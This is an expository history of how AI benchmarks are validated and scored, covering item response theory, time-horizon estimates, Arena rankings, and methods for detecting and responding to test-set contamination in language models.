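Wallach and four colleagues at Microsoft Research next applied the method to benchmarks, where the model is again the test-taker. They presented *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) at that year's meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main conference on language processing. The paper examined four benchmarks that purported to measure whether language systems reproduce stereotypes. Each consists of pairs of sentences that differ in some detail, and a system counts as biased if it systematically favours the stereotyped version.

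The title of "Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon" (2021) comes from an item in StereoSet, one of the four benchmark datasets the paper examines. The item begins with a statement about liking Norwegian salmon, with "Norwegian" misspelled. The model must choose between a sentence about an exchange student who stars in art shows and one about an exchange student who stars in the football team. StereoSet classifies the item as a test of racial stereotypes.

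Four of the researchers read samples from each benchmark and listed the faults they found. Some were basic, such as typing errors and sentences of very different lengths, while others concerned the stereotypes themselves. The four then estimated how many items had no faults and how many had none worse than the basic ones. An in-house editor later counted each kind of fault in the same samples, which had about 100 items each, or 120 for Winogender.

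| Benchmark | Pairs | No fault | At most basic faults | Editor's most frequent fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, within a sentence | 2,106 | 6% | 10% | Groups or traits that can't be compared (39) |
| StereoSet, between sentences | 2,123 | 0% | 9% | Mismatched topics (49) |
| CrowS-Pairs | 1,508 | 3% | 7% | No real contrast between stereotype and alternative (33) |
| WinoBias, two halves | 1,584 | 38% and 22% | 48% and 28% | Unnatural wording (28) |
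| Winogender | 120 | 58% | 59% | Harmless or irrelevant stereotype (4) |

Most items in StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs have faults that proofreading could not fix. Even if every basic fault is ignored, 10% or less of each dataset is usable. One StereoSet item, for example, compares how likely a model is to describe a mother as "caring" or "mean". Blodgett and colleagues point out that the harmful belief is that mothers are more caring than fathers, and an item that never mentions fathers can't detect it.

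The scoring of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs also has problems. On both, a model counts as unbiased if it rates the stereotyped sentence as more likely than the alternative half the time. But some alternatives are plain facts, which a good model should rate as more likely, and some are as offensive as the stereotypes. Neither metric includes a test of statistical significance.

But the inventory depends on judgment, and the two sets of readers sometimes disagreed. The researchers found fault with about 50 of Winogender's 120 items, whereas the editor marked only seven faults, though the editor's list left out three of the categories. The findings on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs are more reliable because both readings found many faults. Winogender and WinoBias probably did better because their makers had a narrower aim, which was to test whether a system links "he" or "she" to an occupation according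 to stereotype. Their makers also wrote the items themselves. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs relied on crowdworkers, who may supply a wider range of stereotypes but need much more guidance about what counts as one.

### Benchmarks of "general" ability

In the same year, five researchers extended the argument from stereotype tests, a specialized part of the field, to its most prestigious benchmarks. They were Deborah Raji of the Mozilla Foundation and Berkeley; Emily Bender and Amandalynne Paullada, linguists at the University of Washington; and Emily Denton and Alex Hanna of Google. Several were known for work on bias in face recognition and language models. Their paper appeared in a new NeurIPS track for datasets and benchmarks.

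*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) takes its title from a Sesame Street storybook about a museum that claims to show everything in the world. The paper compares that museum to ImageNet and to GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a 2018 collection of English language tasks. GLUE's makers had asked colleagues informally for ideas, received 30 proposals, and eliminated many for practical reasons such as licensing, awkward formats or too little room for improvement. About nine tasks remained, none of them specifically about how context changes what a speaker means. The collection also mixed knowledge of English with knowledge of the world, so a model could fail an item because it did not know a fact, even if it understood the sentence.

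ImageNet's makers took its categories from a dictionary database built for another purpose. About 45% of the images in its 2011 version came from the United States, and about 1% each came from China and India.

The museum comparison is weaker than it seems, because every test is finite. An opinion poll of 1,000 people can still support a conclusion about a whole country if the pollster chose them well. Cronbach and Meehl applied the same principle to test content in 1955, when they required testers to define a universe of items and sample from it systematically. GLUE's creators defined no such universe, which is the stronger part of the criticism by Raji and colleagues. For ImageNet, the criticism applies to claims about "visual understanding" but much less to the ranking of image classifiers, which also held on other image datasets.

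Machine learning researchers had voiced such doubts before, but without using validity theory. In 2012 Kiri Wagstaff remarked that many researchers had tried to build the best classifier for irises or mushrooms, with no apparent effect on botany or mycology. The fairness researchers added a vocabulary for saying which inference had failed and methods for checking it.

Raji and colleagues called for benchmarks that each cover a concrete, well-defined task, rather than larger ones. They wanted researchers interested in broader abilities to use audits, systematic suites of test items and error analysis instead.

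### How benchmark builders responded by 2021

GLUE's makers had already found some of its limits when they released a harder successor, SuperGLUE, in 2019. GLUE contained only tasks that involved classifying sentences or pairs of sentences, so they added question answering and other formats. They still presented SuperGLUE as a measure of general-purpose language understanding. Blodgett and colleagues observed that tests for stereotypes were being added to its leaderboard before anyone had established whether such tests worked.

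Samuel Bowman, who had helped build SuperGLUE and CrowS-Pairs, took up the question of validity in a 2021 paper with George Dahl on how to repair language benchmarks. They listed validity as a requirement but wrote that "we know of no simple test" for it. Validity is harder to establish than a standard error is to calculate, because it requires an argument from several kinds of evidence. Bowman and Julian Michael, who also helped build SuperGLUE, commented on drafts of Raji's paper.

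Companies had less reason to be careful. In January 2021 Microsoft, which employed Wallach and Blodgett, announced that its language model DeBERTa had surpassed human performance on SuperGLUE, and called this "an important milestone toward general AI". The new NeurIPS track gave critics of benchmarks a place to publish. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), which appeared there, criticized fairness researchers for testing algorithms on COMPAS data because earlier papers had done so. But the checklist that NeurIPS introduced that year had a question about error bars and none about whether a benchmark measured the ability in its name. Construct validity had therefore reached only the lowest of the four levels of uptake, discussion in papers.

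## 2016 to 2026: Item response theory as a tool for shorter tests and rankings

Item response theory (IRT) came to machine learning from psychometrics as working software, unlike construct validity, which came as an argument in papers. IRT uses a table of right and wrong answers to estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of test items together. Testing companies use it for exams such as the SAT and the GRE, partly because it lets them compare people who answered different questions. Machine learning researchers had the same need once they were testing hundreds of models on dozens of benchmarks, and they also hoped to save money.

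### The two-parameter model

In the most common version, the probability that a test-taker answers an item correctly is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}.$$

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty, the ability at which the chance of success is 50%. The discrimination, a, determines how steeply the chance rises around that point. Suppose an item has a = 1.5 and b = 1. A test-taker with an ability of 2 has an 82% chance of answering it correctly, and one with an ability of 0 has an 18% chance. If a were only 0.5, the chances would be 62% and 38%, and a correct answer would be much weaker evidence of ability.

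To fit the model, a computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make the observed answers most probable. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the analyst has to choose them. The simpler Rasch model gives every item the same discrimination. Another version adds a minimum probability of a correct answer to account for lucky guesses. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) sets this minimum at 1/k for a multiple-choice question with k options.

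Plain accuracy counts every item equally. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, point out that this amounts to classical test theory, an older psychometric approach that treats a score as a true score plus random error. In the two-parameter model, the ability estimate also depends on which items a test-taker gets right. For example, a test might have ten items of difficulty 0, five with a discrimination of 2 and five with 0.5. If model A answers only the high-discrimination items correctly and model B only the low-discrimination ones, both score 50%, but A's estimated ability is 0.86 and B's is −0.86.

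The same reasoning shows how to shorten a test. Each item contributes $a^2P(1-P)$ to the precision of the ability estimate, and the standard error is one over the square root of the total. When the items' difficulty matches the candidate's ability, 20 items with a = 1.5 give a standard error of 0.3, and a test would need about 178 items with a = 0.5 to match that. Computerised exams therefore choose each new question to suit the current estimate of the candidate's ability. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) applies this idea to language models.

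### Two assumptions that language models strain

IRT normally assumes local independence: once a test-taker's ability, θ, is known, their answer to one item gives no further information about their answer to another. A reading test can violate this if five questions concern one passage, because a pupil who misreads the passage will probably miss all five. A similar problem arises when part of a benchmark was in a language model's training data, since the model will get that whole group of items right for a reason unrelated to its ability.

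Error bars also come out too short when analysts count repeated runs on one task as if they were runs on different tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that estimates the length of tasks AI systems can complete. A simple model with independent runs predicted that about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Some of the excess arises because that model treated all tasks that take people equally long as equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian gave each task its own difficulty in a fuller model, but they still included a correlation between runs. Ten runs on one task give much less information than single runs on ten tasks.

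The standard model also assumes one-dimensionality, meaning that a single number describes each test-taker's ability. That is hard to believe of a language model specialised for programming. Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, which might reflect one general ability, but might also happen because larger models do better at most things. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, found that the dominant factor in a large set of leaderboard results appeared to be a proxy for model size. Once Kearns treated size separately, the dominant factor disappeared and the statistical model fitted better.

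### From intelligence tests to leaderboards

Researchers had connected psychometrics with AI long before they used IRT. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) traces the connection to a 1964 program by Evans that solved parts of intelligence tests. In 2003 Bringsjord and Schimanski called for "psychometric AI", the pursuit of systems that would excel on all established and validated tests of mental ability, including tests of creativity and mechanical skill. They used the tests as targets for engineers, while IRT offered a way to examine the tests themselves.

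Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016), in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, objected that researchers in language processing treated all test items as equally difficult and equally good at separating strong systems from weak ones. They collected a large number of human answers, fitted an IRT model to them and placed language systems on the resulting scale. A system's score showed where it would stand in a human population, and high accuracy did not always bring a high score. The scale relies on the assumption that items behave the same way for people and machines, and item parameters may not carry over even from one language to another.

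In 2021, Rodriguez and colleagues fitted item response theory (IRT) models to leaderboard results in "Evaluation examples are not equally informative". According to *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024), this work suggested that IRT could predict a model's answers to unseen items, sort items by difficulty and discrimination, and rank models. Also in 2021, Vania and colleagues used IRT to study which popular benchmarks no longer distinguished between models.

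### MMLU in 100 questions

By then, running one language model through HELM, a broad collection of benchmarks, could cost more than $10,000. Maia Polo and colleagues set out to estimate a model's score on a full benchmark from a small part of it.

The 2024 paper tinyBenchmarks took the published answers of 395 language models and fitted an IRT model to three quarters of them. It allowed each language model several abilities instead of one, trying between 2 and 15. It then sorted the roughly 14,000 questions in MMLU, the college-level knowledge test, into 100 clusters with similar parameters and kept the question nearest the centre of each cluster. A new language model answers only those 100 questions. Each answer counts in proportion to the size of its cluster, and the IRT model predicts the answers to all the other questions.

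The final estimate is a weighted average of the score on the chosen questions and the score that includes the predictions. For a random sample of n questions, the weight on the observed score is

$$\lambda = \frac{B^2}{\sigma^2/n + B^2},$$

where σ² is the variance of answers between items and B is the typical error of the IRT predictions. If σ² is 0.2 and the predictions are typically off by three percentage points, the weight is 31% with 100 questions and 82% with 1,000. The more questions the model has answered, the less the estimate depends on the statistical model being right.

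On MMLU, the average error for recent models was 1.9 percentage points. In a random group of 99 models, the error was within four percentage points for all but one very weak model. On other benchmarks, similar results required 600 of the 29,000 items in the Open LLM Leaderboard, 1,000 of 10,000 in HELM, and 100 of 805 in AlpacaEval.

Using 100 questions instead of 14,000 shortens the test 140-fold, but most of that reduction comes from sampling, not IRT. A simple random sample of about 225 questions would have the same average error for a model that scores 85%, and about 400 would be enough for one that scores 65%. IRT therefore cuts the number of questions by a factor of two to four compared with random sampling. With an error of two points, the short test also cannot reliably rank two models that are one point apart. It suits developers who want a rough score many times during training.

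Maia Polo and colleagues expected larger errors for a model that fails easy questions and answers hard ones, or that is much stronger than the models used to fit the parameters. They recommended refitting the parameters regularly. When they tried 40 models specialised in fields such as biology and finance, the error rose only slightly. But the method was built to predict the full MMLU score, so if MMLU has badly worded questions, or a model was trained on its questions, the short version has the same problem.

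### One scale for many benchmarks

A benchmark stops being useful when the best models get nearly everything right, and its replacement starts a new scale. The research group Epoch AI uses IRT to join the scales in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index treats each benchmark as one exam question, with its own difficulty and slope, and estimates one capability for each model. Models tested on more than one benchmark make it possible to compare the benchmarks' difficulties. A copy of the index from June 2026 combined 41 benchmarks.

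The slope matters as much as the difficulty. Epoch's own illustration uses two benchmarks, both with a difficulty of 145.4:

| Model's capability on the index | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It gives every other model a 90% credible interval, a range that has a 90% probability of containing the true value if the statistical model is right. Most benchmark tables of the period did not report uncertainty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, calls the approach "similar in spirit" to IRT, and Epoch AI describes the work as an early attempt.

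Other data produce a similar ranking. *Messier* (2026), a collection of results from AI agents, reports that its Rasch model ranking has a rank correlation of 0.84 with ECI across 74 models. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI's abilities, found that its main results kept the same direction when it replaced ECI with other scales. This is convergent evidence, but it can't settle what the index measures, because two indices of model size would agree just as well if bigger models do better on nearly every benchmark. Epoch's analysts have also found a second dimension in benchmark scores, which they called "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models stand out on it.

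ECI is now used to support important claims about AI progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times), and that Anthropic's rate of progress on ECI had also roughly doubled. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

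A doubled rate is meaningful only if ten points represent as much progress near the bottom of the scale as near the top. The logistic curve in the IRT formula determines the spacing of the scale. A curve of another shape might fit the same scores about as well but space the scale differently, so the acceleration partly depends on the choice of formula. The interval does not include that uncertainty.

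### Difficulty measured in human time

METR avoids an arbitrary scale by using the time skilled people take on a task as a proxy for its difficulty. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) describes this as the reverse of IRT, which infers difficulty from the answers. The 228 software tasks usually had about four human attempts each, and METR averaged the times of the successful ones. For the 29% of tasks without usable timings, it relied on an expert's estimate.

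For each AI system, METR then fits

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t,$$

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes. The 50% time horizon is the t at which p is one half, or $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. With β = 0.5 and a horizon of one hour, a system would succeed on 73% of 15-minute tasks and 27% of four-hour tasks.

METR (2026) cautions that the time horizon does not measure how long an AI can work on its own, and that the estimates are imprecise. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

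Nguyen and Fithian found that human time was a good proxy for a task's difficulty for AI over the whole range, but that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore a much smaller advance than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and look the same on METR's chart. When they replaced the straight line relating human time to difficulty with a curve, they predicted results on unseen tasks better. Some horizons from the GPT-4 era moved outside METR's 95% intervals, while those of the strongest systems barely changed. They did not dispute the exponential trend.

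That trend also held when ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human timings. The time in which horizons double never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the timings as large as the difference between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

Human time is a weaker proxy for difficulty on some other tasks. METR found little relation between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks. Nguyen and Fithian also warned that longer tasks may not follow the pattern of the existing ones. This warning now matters in practice, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities of public models are also getting harder to measure.

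*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) extrapolates time horizons from ECI scores and compares them with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' figures. METR did not measure the extrapolated horizons, so part of the gap may come from the extrapolation and part from the difference between self-contained test tasks and messy real projects.

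### Votes in place of right answers

Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023, has no answer key. A visitor types a request, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. To turn the votes into a ranking, the site uses a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor i a strength $\theta_i$, and the probability that i beats j is

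$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}.$$

The Arena's model is the Rasch model with an opponent in place of the item. The Arena converts strengths to the Elo scale used in chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A model with a 100-point lead is therefore expected to win about 64% of the votes that pick a winner.

Each score comes with a 95% confidence interval. If two models were compared directly in 1,000 votes and one won 64% of them, it would lead by 100 points, with an interval of about 22 points either side. The interval assumes that the votes are independent and reflects only chance variation in them, so it can't show whether voters prefer correct answers or merely long and confident ones. The statistical model also rules out cycles, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, though voters with different requests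 could produce one.

The interval also doesn't account for companies choosing which results to publish. Kearns cites a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues, which found that selective reporting of commercial models' results had distorted the Arena's comparisons. If a company enters ten equally good versions of a model, each with a standard error of 11 points, and publishes only the best result, it gains about 17 points on average. The same best-of-ten effect inflated neural-network scores in the 2010s.

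### The checks that came with the method

Before trusting an IRT model's estimates, psychometricians check whether one dimension is enough, whether the curves fit the individual items, whether the items work alike for different groups, and whether the result measures the intended construct. Machine learning researchers mostly adopted the estimation methods before these checks. Epoch's published method includes strict convergence rules but no test of whether a single dimension fits. Maia Polo and colleagues thoroughly checked that their short test predicted the long one, and had no reason to examine what the long one measured. Stopping there is reasonable for a developer who only wants a cheaper MMLU score, but less so for an index that people use to judge how fast AI is advancing.

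METR is a partial exception. While revising its tasks, METR (2026) stressed that it needed to define the distribution of tasks it wanted to measure, much as Cronbach and Meehl had required testers to define a universe of items. Nguyen and Fithian's checklist for horizons begins with whether the tasks represent real ones and whether two numbers, an ability and a difficulty, are enough. They assumed both were true and tested only how human time relates to difficulty. Their analysis appeared in October 2026, after politicians and journalists had been citing the chart for months.

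Some researchers did use IRT to find problems with the test. If strong models fail an item about as often as weak ones, its discrimination is close to zero. If they fail it more often, its discrimination is negative and the answer key may be wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues used their 2021 leaderboard model to look for annotation errors in this way. *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?* (2025) uses an IRT model in which the highest possible chance of success can be below 100% when an item is ambiguous, though its aim is to choose informative items for human graders. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* sets aside every item that the three strongest reference models all answer correctly and estimates ability from the rest.

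*The Price of Intelligence* (2026), an economic study of what AI services cost, makes the fullest use of IRT. It adjusts prices for quality using a capability scale, which it builds with a version of IRT designed for continuous scores. It tests the benchmarks that link older models to newer ones before relying on them, and refits the scale with different linking benchmarks in case contamination had made the original ones unreliable.

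## 2020 to 2026: Test contamination and the move to private and renewed tests

Item response theory counts every right answer as evidence of ability, so it can't help when a model has trained on the questions. Language models often have, because published questions end up in the web text that developers train them on. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched several large collections of web text for test items. A crawl from January 2025 contained 10% of the problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school pupils. Questions spread through papers, blog posts and code repositories, so a developer who avoids the benchmark's website may still collect them.

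### Why contamination can change rankings

The ranking of image classifiers on ImageNet survived years of test reuse. Unlike those classifiers, language models are trained on different and mostly secret datasets, so one model's training data may include a test that another's does not.

Suppose a model would honestly answer a share p of the items correctly, and that it has memorised a random share c of them. Its score is then

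$$c + (1-c)\,p.$$

If every model has memorised the same half of a test, two models that would otherwise score 80% and 70% will score 90% and 85%. The scores are too high and the gap is half what it should be, but the order is right. If only the weaker model has memorised any of the test, it will score higher than the stronger one when it has memorised more than a third.

*CoEval* (2026) produced such a reversal on purpose by training a very small model on 200 public science questions until it answered all of them correctly. OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o mini scored 84.5% on the same questions. On 100 fresh questions of the same kind, the small model fell to 74% and GPT-4o mini scored 81%. That seven-point gap is only about 1.2 standard errors, so the experiment is stronger evidence that contamination can rank the wrong model first than that GPT-4o mini is the better model. It is also an extreme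 case, since few developers would train a model on an entire test until it had memorized the answers.

*Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of French and English models, tested contamination under conditions closer to real training. The team added increasing amounts of benchmark data to the last stage of training. Scores rose to the level of the best models of similar size but not far beyond it, and each increase in benchmark data helped less than the one before. The team stressed that this did not prove that the rival models had cheated, but it showed that a developer could reach a competitive score this way. Outsiders who can't see the training data have to trust that developers haven't done so.

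### Searching the training text

The most direct check for contamination is to search the training data for the test items. OpenAI did this for every benchmark reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. The team flagged any item that shared a run of 13 words with the training text. They had meant to delete the overlapping text before training, but a bug left some of it in, and retraining would have cost too much, so they scored GPT-3 a second time on only the items without a match.

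The filter flagged more than half the items in a quarter of the benchmarks, yet most scores hardly changed on the clean items. Many matches were harmless. On three reading-comprehension tests the filter flagged over 90% of the items, but in every case the team inspected, the training data contained only the passage, not the question and answer. But the training text did include 132 items from the Winograd test, in which a model must work out what a pronoun refers to, and GPT-3 scored 2.6% lower on that test's clean items.

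A lower score on the unflagged items does not prove memorisation either. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, GPT-3 scored three points lower on those items. But so did a model 25 times smaller, which had far less capacity to memorise, so the flagged items may have been easier. OpenAI marked the PIQA and Winograd results with an asterisk.

Checks for text overlap can also miss contamination. *Do Smaller Language Models Answer Contextualised Questions Through Memorisation Or Generalisation?* (2023) points out that they detect only exact runs of words, so paraphrased questions go undetected. The checks also cover only benchmarks that exist when the developer runs them. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), on DeepMind's Gopher, describes removing training documents that resembled test documents too closely, but notes that new benchmarks keep appearing and that retraining is expensive.

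A canary string makes it easier to find test questions in training data. Benchmark makers put a unique sequence of characters in their files, and model developers delete any document that contains it. This works only if developers look for the string and people who copy the questions copy the string too, so it misses a forum post that quotes one question without the string.

*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports a thorough contamination check. For each benchmark, the paper gives the number of items that share a 13-word run with the training text, and it confirms that one benchmark's canary string appears in no training prompt. To test the search, the team planted 28 training passages in benchmark items, and the search found all of them. Only the developer can run such a check, because nobody else has the training text.

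### Testing the model from outside

In 2023 a group at Stanford found a way to test for contamination without the training data. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, relied on the fact that the order of questions in a benchmark's file is usually arbitrary. A model that has never seen the file has no reason to prefer that order. The tester asks the model how probable it finds the file in its published order, then repeats this for m random shuffles. If the model finds k of the shuffled versions more probable than the original, the p-value is

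$$p = \frac{k+1}{m+1}.$$

If none of 99 shuffles is more probable than the published order, p is 0.01. This is an ordinary permutation test from statistics, and it limits the rate of false alarms, which a search for matching text does not.

To check whether the test could catch real contamination, the group trained a model on Wikipedia text with ten test sets mixed in. A faster version of the test gave p-values near zero for every set that appeared at least ten times and sometimes detected one that appeared only twice. The group then examined four public models and found little sign of widespread contamination. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) later applied the test to models with 7 billion parameters and flagged several multilingual benchmarks. One of them, XQuAD, has several questions about each passage. If those questions sit together in the file, a model may assign a higher probability to the published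 order without having seen it, so some of these results could be false alarms.

A significant result also does not show how many points the model gained. The larger obstacle is that the test needs the probabilities a model assigns to text, and companies that sell access to closed models often hide them. *From Small to Large*, a medical study from November 2026, therefore had to use a cruder method. It gave models the first half of each of 180 examination questions and asked for the rest, either naming the dataset or not. Naming it made almost no difference to the average similarity between the models' completions and the original text (22.4 against 22.3 on a 100-point scale). The models completed a question almost word for word in 10 of 2,160 attempts with the name and 4 of 2,160 without it, so there was no sign of verbatim memorisation.

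A related method hides part of an item that a reader could not deduce, such as one of the wrong answers, and asks the model to fill it in. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all recovered the hidden part much more often on existing benchmarks than on newly written ones.

The clearest evidence of contamination comes from models that reproduce the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four public base models, which are language models not yet trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model a question and let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out the test's next questions in order, with their answers, and reproduced a spelling mistake in one programming problem. The researchers counted an item as leaked only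 if the complete question and answer matched. They then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked item wrong.

| Base model | HumanEval problems recited | Average score | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

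ERNIE drops from first to last when the problems it recited are counted as wrong. This adjustment is harsh, because a model might have solved some leaked problems without having seen them. On the arithmetic test GSM8K, ERNIE recited 80.1% of the problems, and the adjustment lowered its score from 91.2% to 17.2%. These figures imply that it solved about 86% of the problems it did not recite, compared with 92% of those it did. It may also have memorised some problems that it did not recite. ERNIE's true ability on GSM8K therefore lies somewhere between 17.2% and 91.2%, and narrowing that range would require new questions.

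### GSM1k and other fresh tests

The data company Scale AI wrote such questions in 2024. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) followed the example of the ImageNet replication and created GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems that imitate GSM8K. They hired people to write the problems without help from any language model, and matched them to GSM8K in number of steps and size of answers.

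The group then checked that GSM1k was no harder than GSM8K. People shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k identified the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data was collected before GSM8K was published, did about equally well on both tests.

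Some models lost up to 8 percentage points on the new problems in GSM1k, and nearly every version of Microsoft's Phi and Mistral's models did worse. Chance alone could produce a gap of about three points between two tests of this size for a model that solves about 80% of the problems, so the largest drops are real. The best models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, did about as well on GSM1k as on GSM8K. Even the worst affected models could still do arithmetic, and Phi-2, which lost 6 points, solved more than half of the new problems.

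Memorisation explains only part of the gap. Models that assigned the GSM8K text a higher probability tended to have larger score drops on GSM1k, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One model's score dropped sharply even though it did not assign the text an especially high probability. The Llema models' scores barely dropped, although their developers had found a few GSM8K items in the training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers trained on problems similar to those in GSM8K or chose among versions of a model by their GSM8K scores. Both practices can inflate a score without putting test items in the training data.

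Results from newer models are similarly mixed. *MathArena* (2025) tests models on mathematics competitions as soon as they take place. Many models scored 10% to 20% higher on the 2024 AIME than on the 2025 one, which suggests contamination, although the two exams may also differ in difficulty. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2024 comparison that controlled for difficulty by building a matching version of a public question-answering test, which had to pass four statistical checks of similarity. Some of the 20 models scored as much as 16 points higher on the public version.

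*DSEffi-Bench* (2026), a test of data-science programming, found that contamination made little difference. It split its 1,000 tasks by whether the underlying question had appeared online before or after June 2024. The 16 models' pass rates were 3.5% lower on the newer tasks on average, and their ranking was almost the same (rank correlation 0.95). However, only 96 tasks were from after June 2024, and models released in 2026 may have trained on those as well. *LongSocialBench* (2026) tested 18 models on online discussions from 2008 to 2018 and on discussions from early 2026, which they were much less likely to have seen. It found no systematic advantage on the older discussions, and the six leading closed models did about two points better on the recent ones. But the old discussions came from Stack Exchange and the new ones from Hacker News, so a difference between the websites could have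 hidden a small effect of contamination.

Coding agents, which work through a software task in many steps, show larger effects. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated a test that slightly changes the requirements or starting code of 89 known tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The changes may have made the tasks harder, so these drops are not clear evidence of contamination. In a second, more telling experiment, Kimi K3.1 Pro was asked to list the instructions it had received. For 34 of 66 tasks, it included rules that appeared only in the hidden grading tests, while its predecessor did so for 6. In one task, which asked for a harmony in the style of Bach, Kimi K3.1 Pro gave the permitted range of each of the four voices, although the instructions gave no ranges.

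### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on this benchmark, which it had helped create, and advised other developers to do the same. The original SWE-bench asks a model to repair real faults reported in open-source software. In 2024, OpenAI paid engineers to select 500 sound tasks for SWE-bench Verified, and companies then routinely quoted scores on this set when they released new models.

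OpenAI gave faulty tasks and contamination as its two reasons. Engineers had reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier OpenAI model often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, usually tests that rejected correct repairs. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole set. OpenAI also found that every leading model it examined could reproduce details of some tasks or their original solutions. It had used GPT-5 to question three models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, for up to 15 turns about each task. Gemini produced the solution to one task from its identification number alone.

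The faulty tests made memorisation more useful. In one task, a repair passed only if it used a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description did not clearly require. GPT-5.2 recalled from the software's release notes that the setting existed. A model that did not remember this could have repaired the fault correctly and still failed. OpenAI did not estimate how many points memorisation had added.

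OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, having found fewer and milder signs of contamination in it. Scores on that test rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of the test's tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. A test with little contamination can therefore still be a poor one. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks and prevents models from looking up solutions during the test. But the original software and the fixes to it are public, so models may still have learned them in training.

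A benchmark can stay in circulation after one company retires it. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, for example, is still online, though it now labels the test "Flawed."

### What examiners do about exposed questions

Professional examiners expect questions to leak and plan for it. Large testing programmes keep banks of questions they have already tried out on real candidates. They cap how often each question appears and retire questions that too many people have seen. They also write parallel forms, different versions of an examination built to the same specification.

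Benchmark makers have adopted parts of this system since 2023. Scale AI kept GSM1k private, held back a few extra problems in case the rest leaked, and promised to publish everything by June 2025. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, has a public leaderboard but publishes only sample questions. Other makers renew their tests. MathArena uses problems from each new competition, and *Kimi-Dev* (2025) describes SWE-bench-Live, which adds new software faults every month. Makers have to keep adding questions because a question is certain to be new only to models that finished training before it was published.

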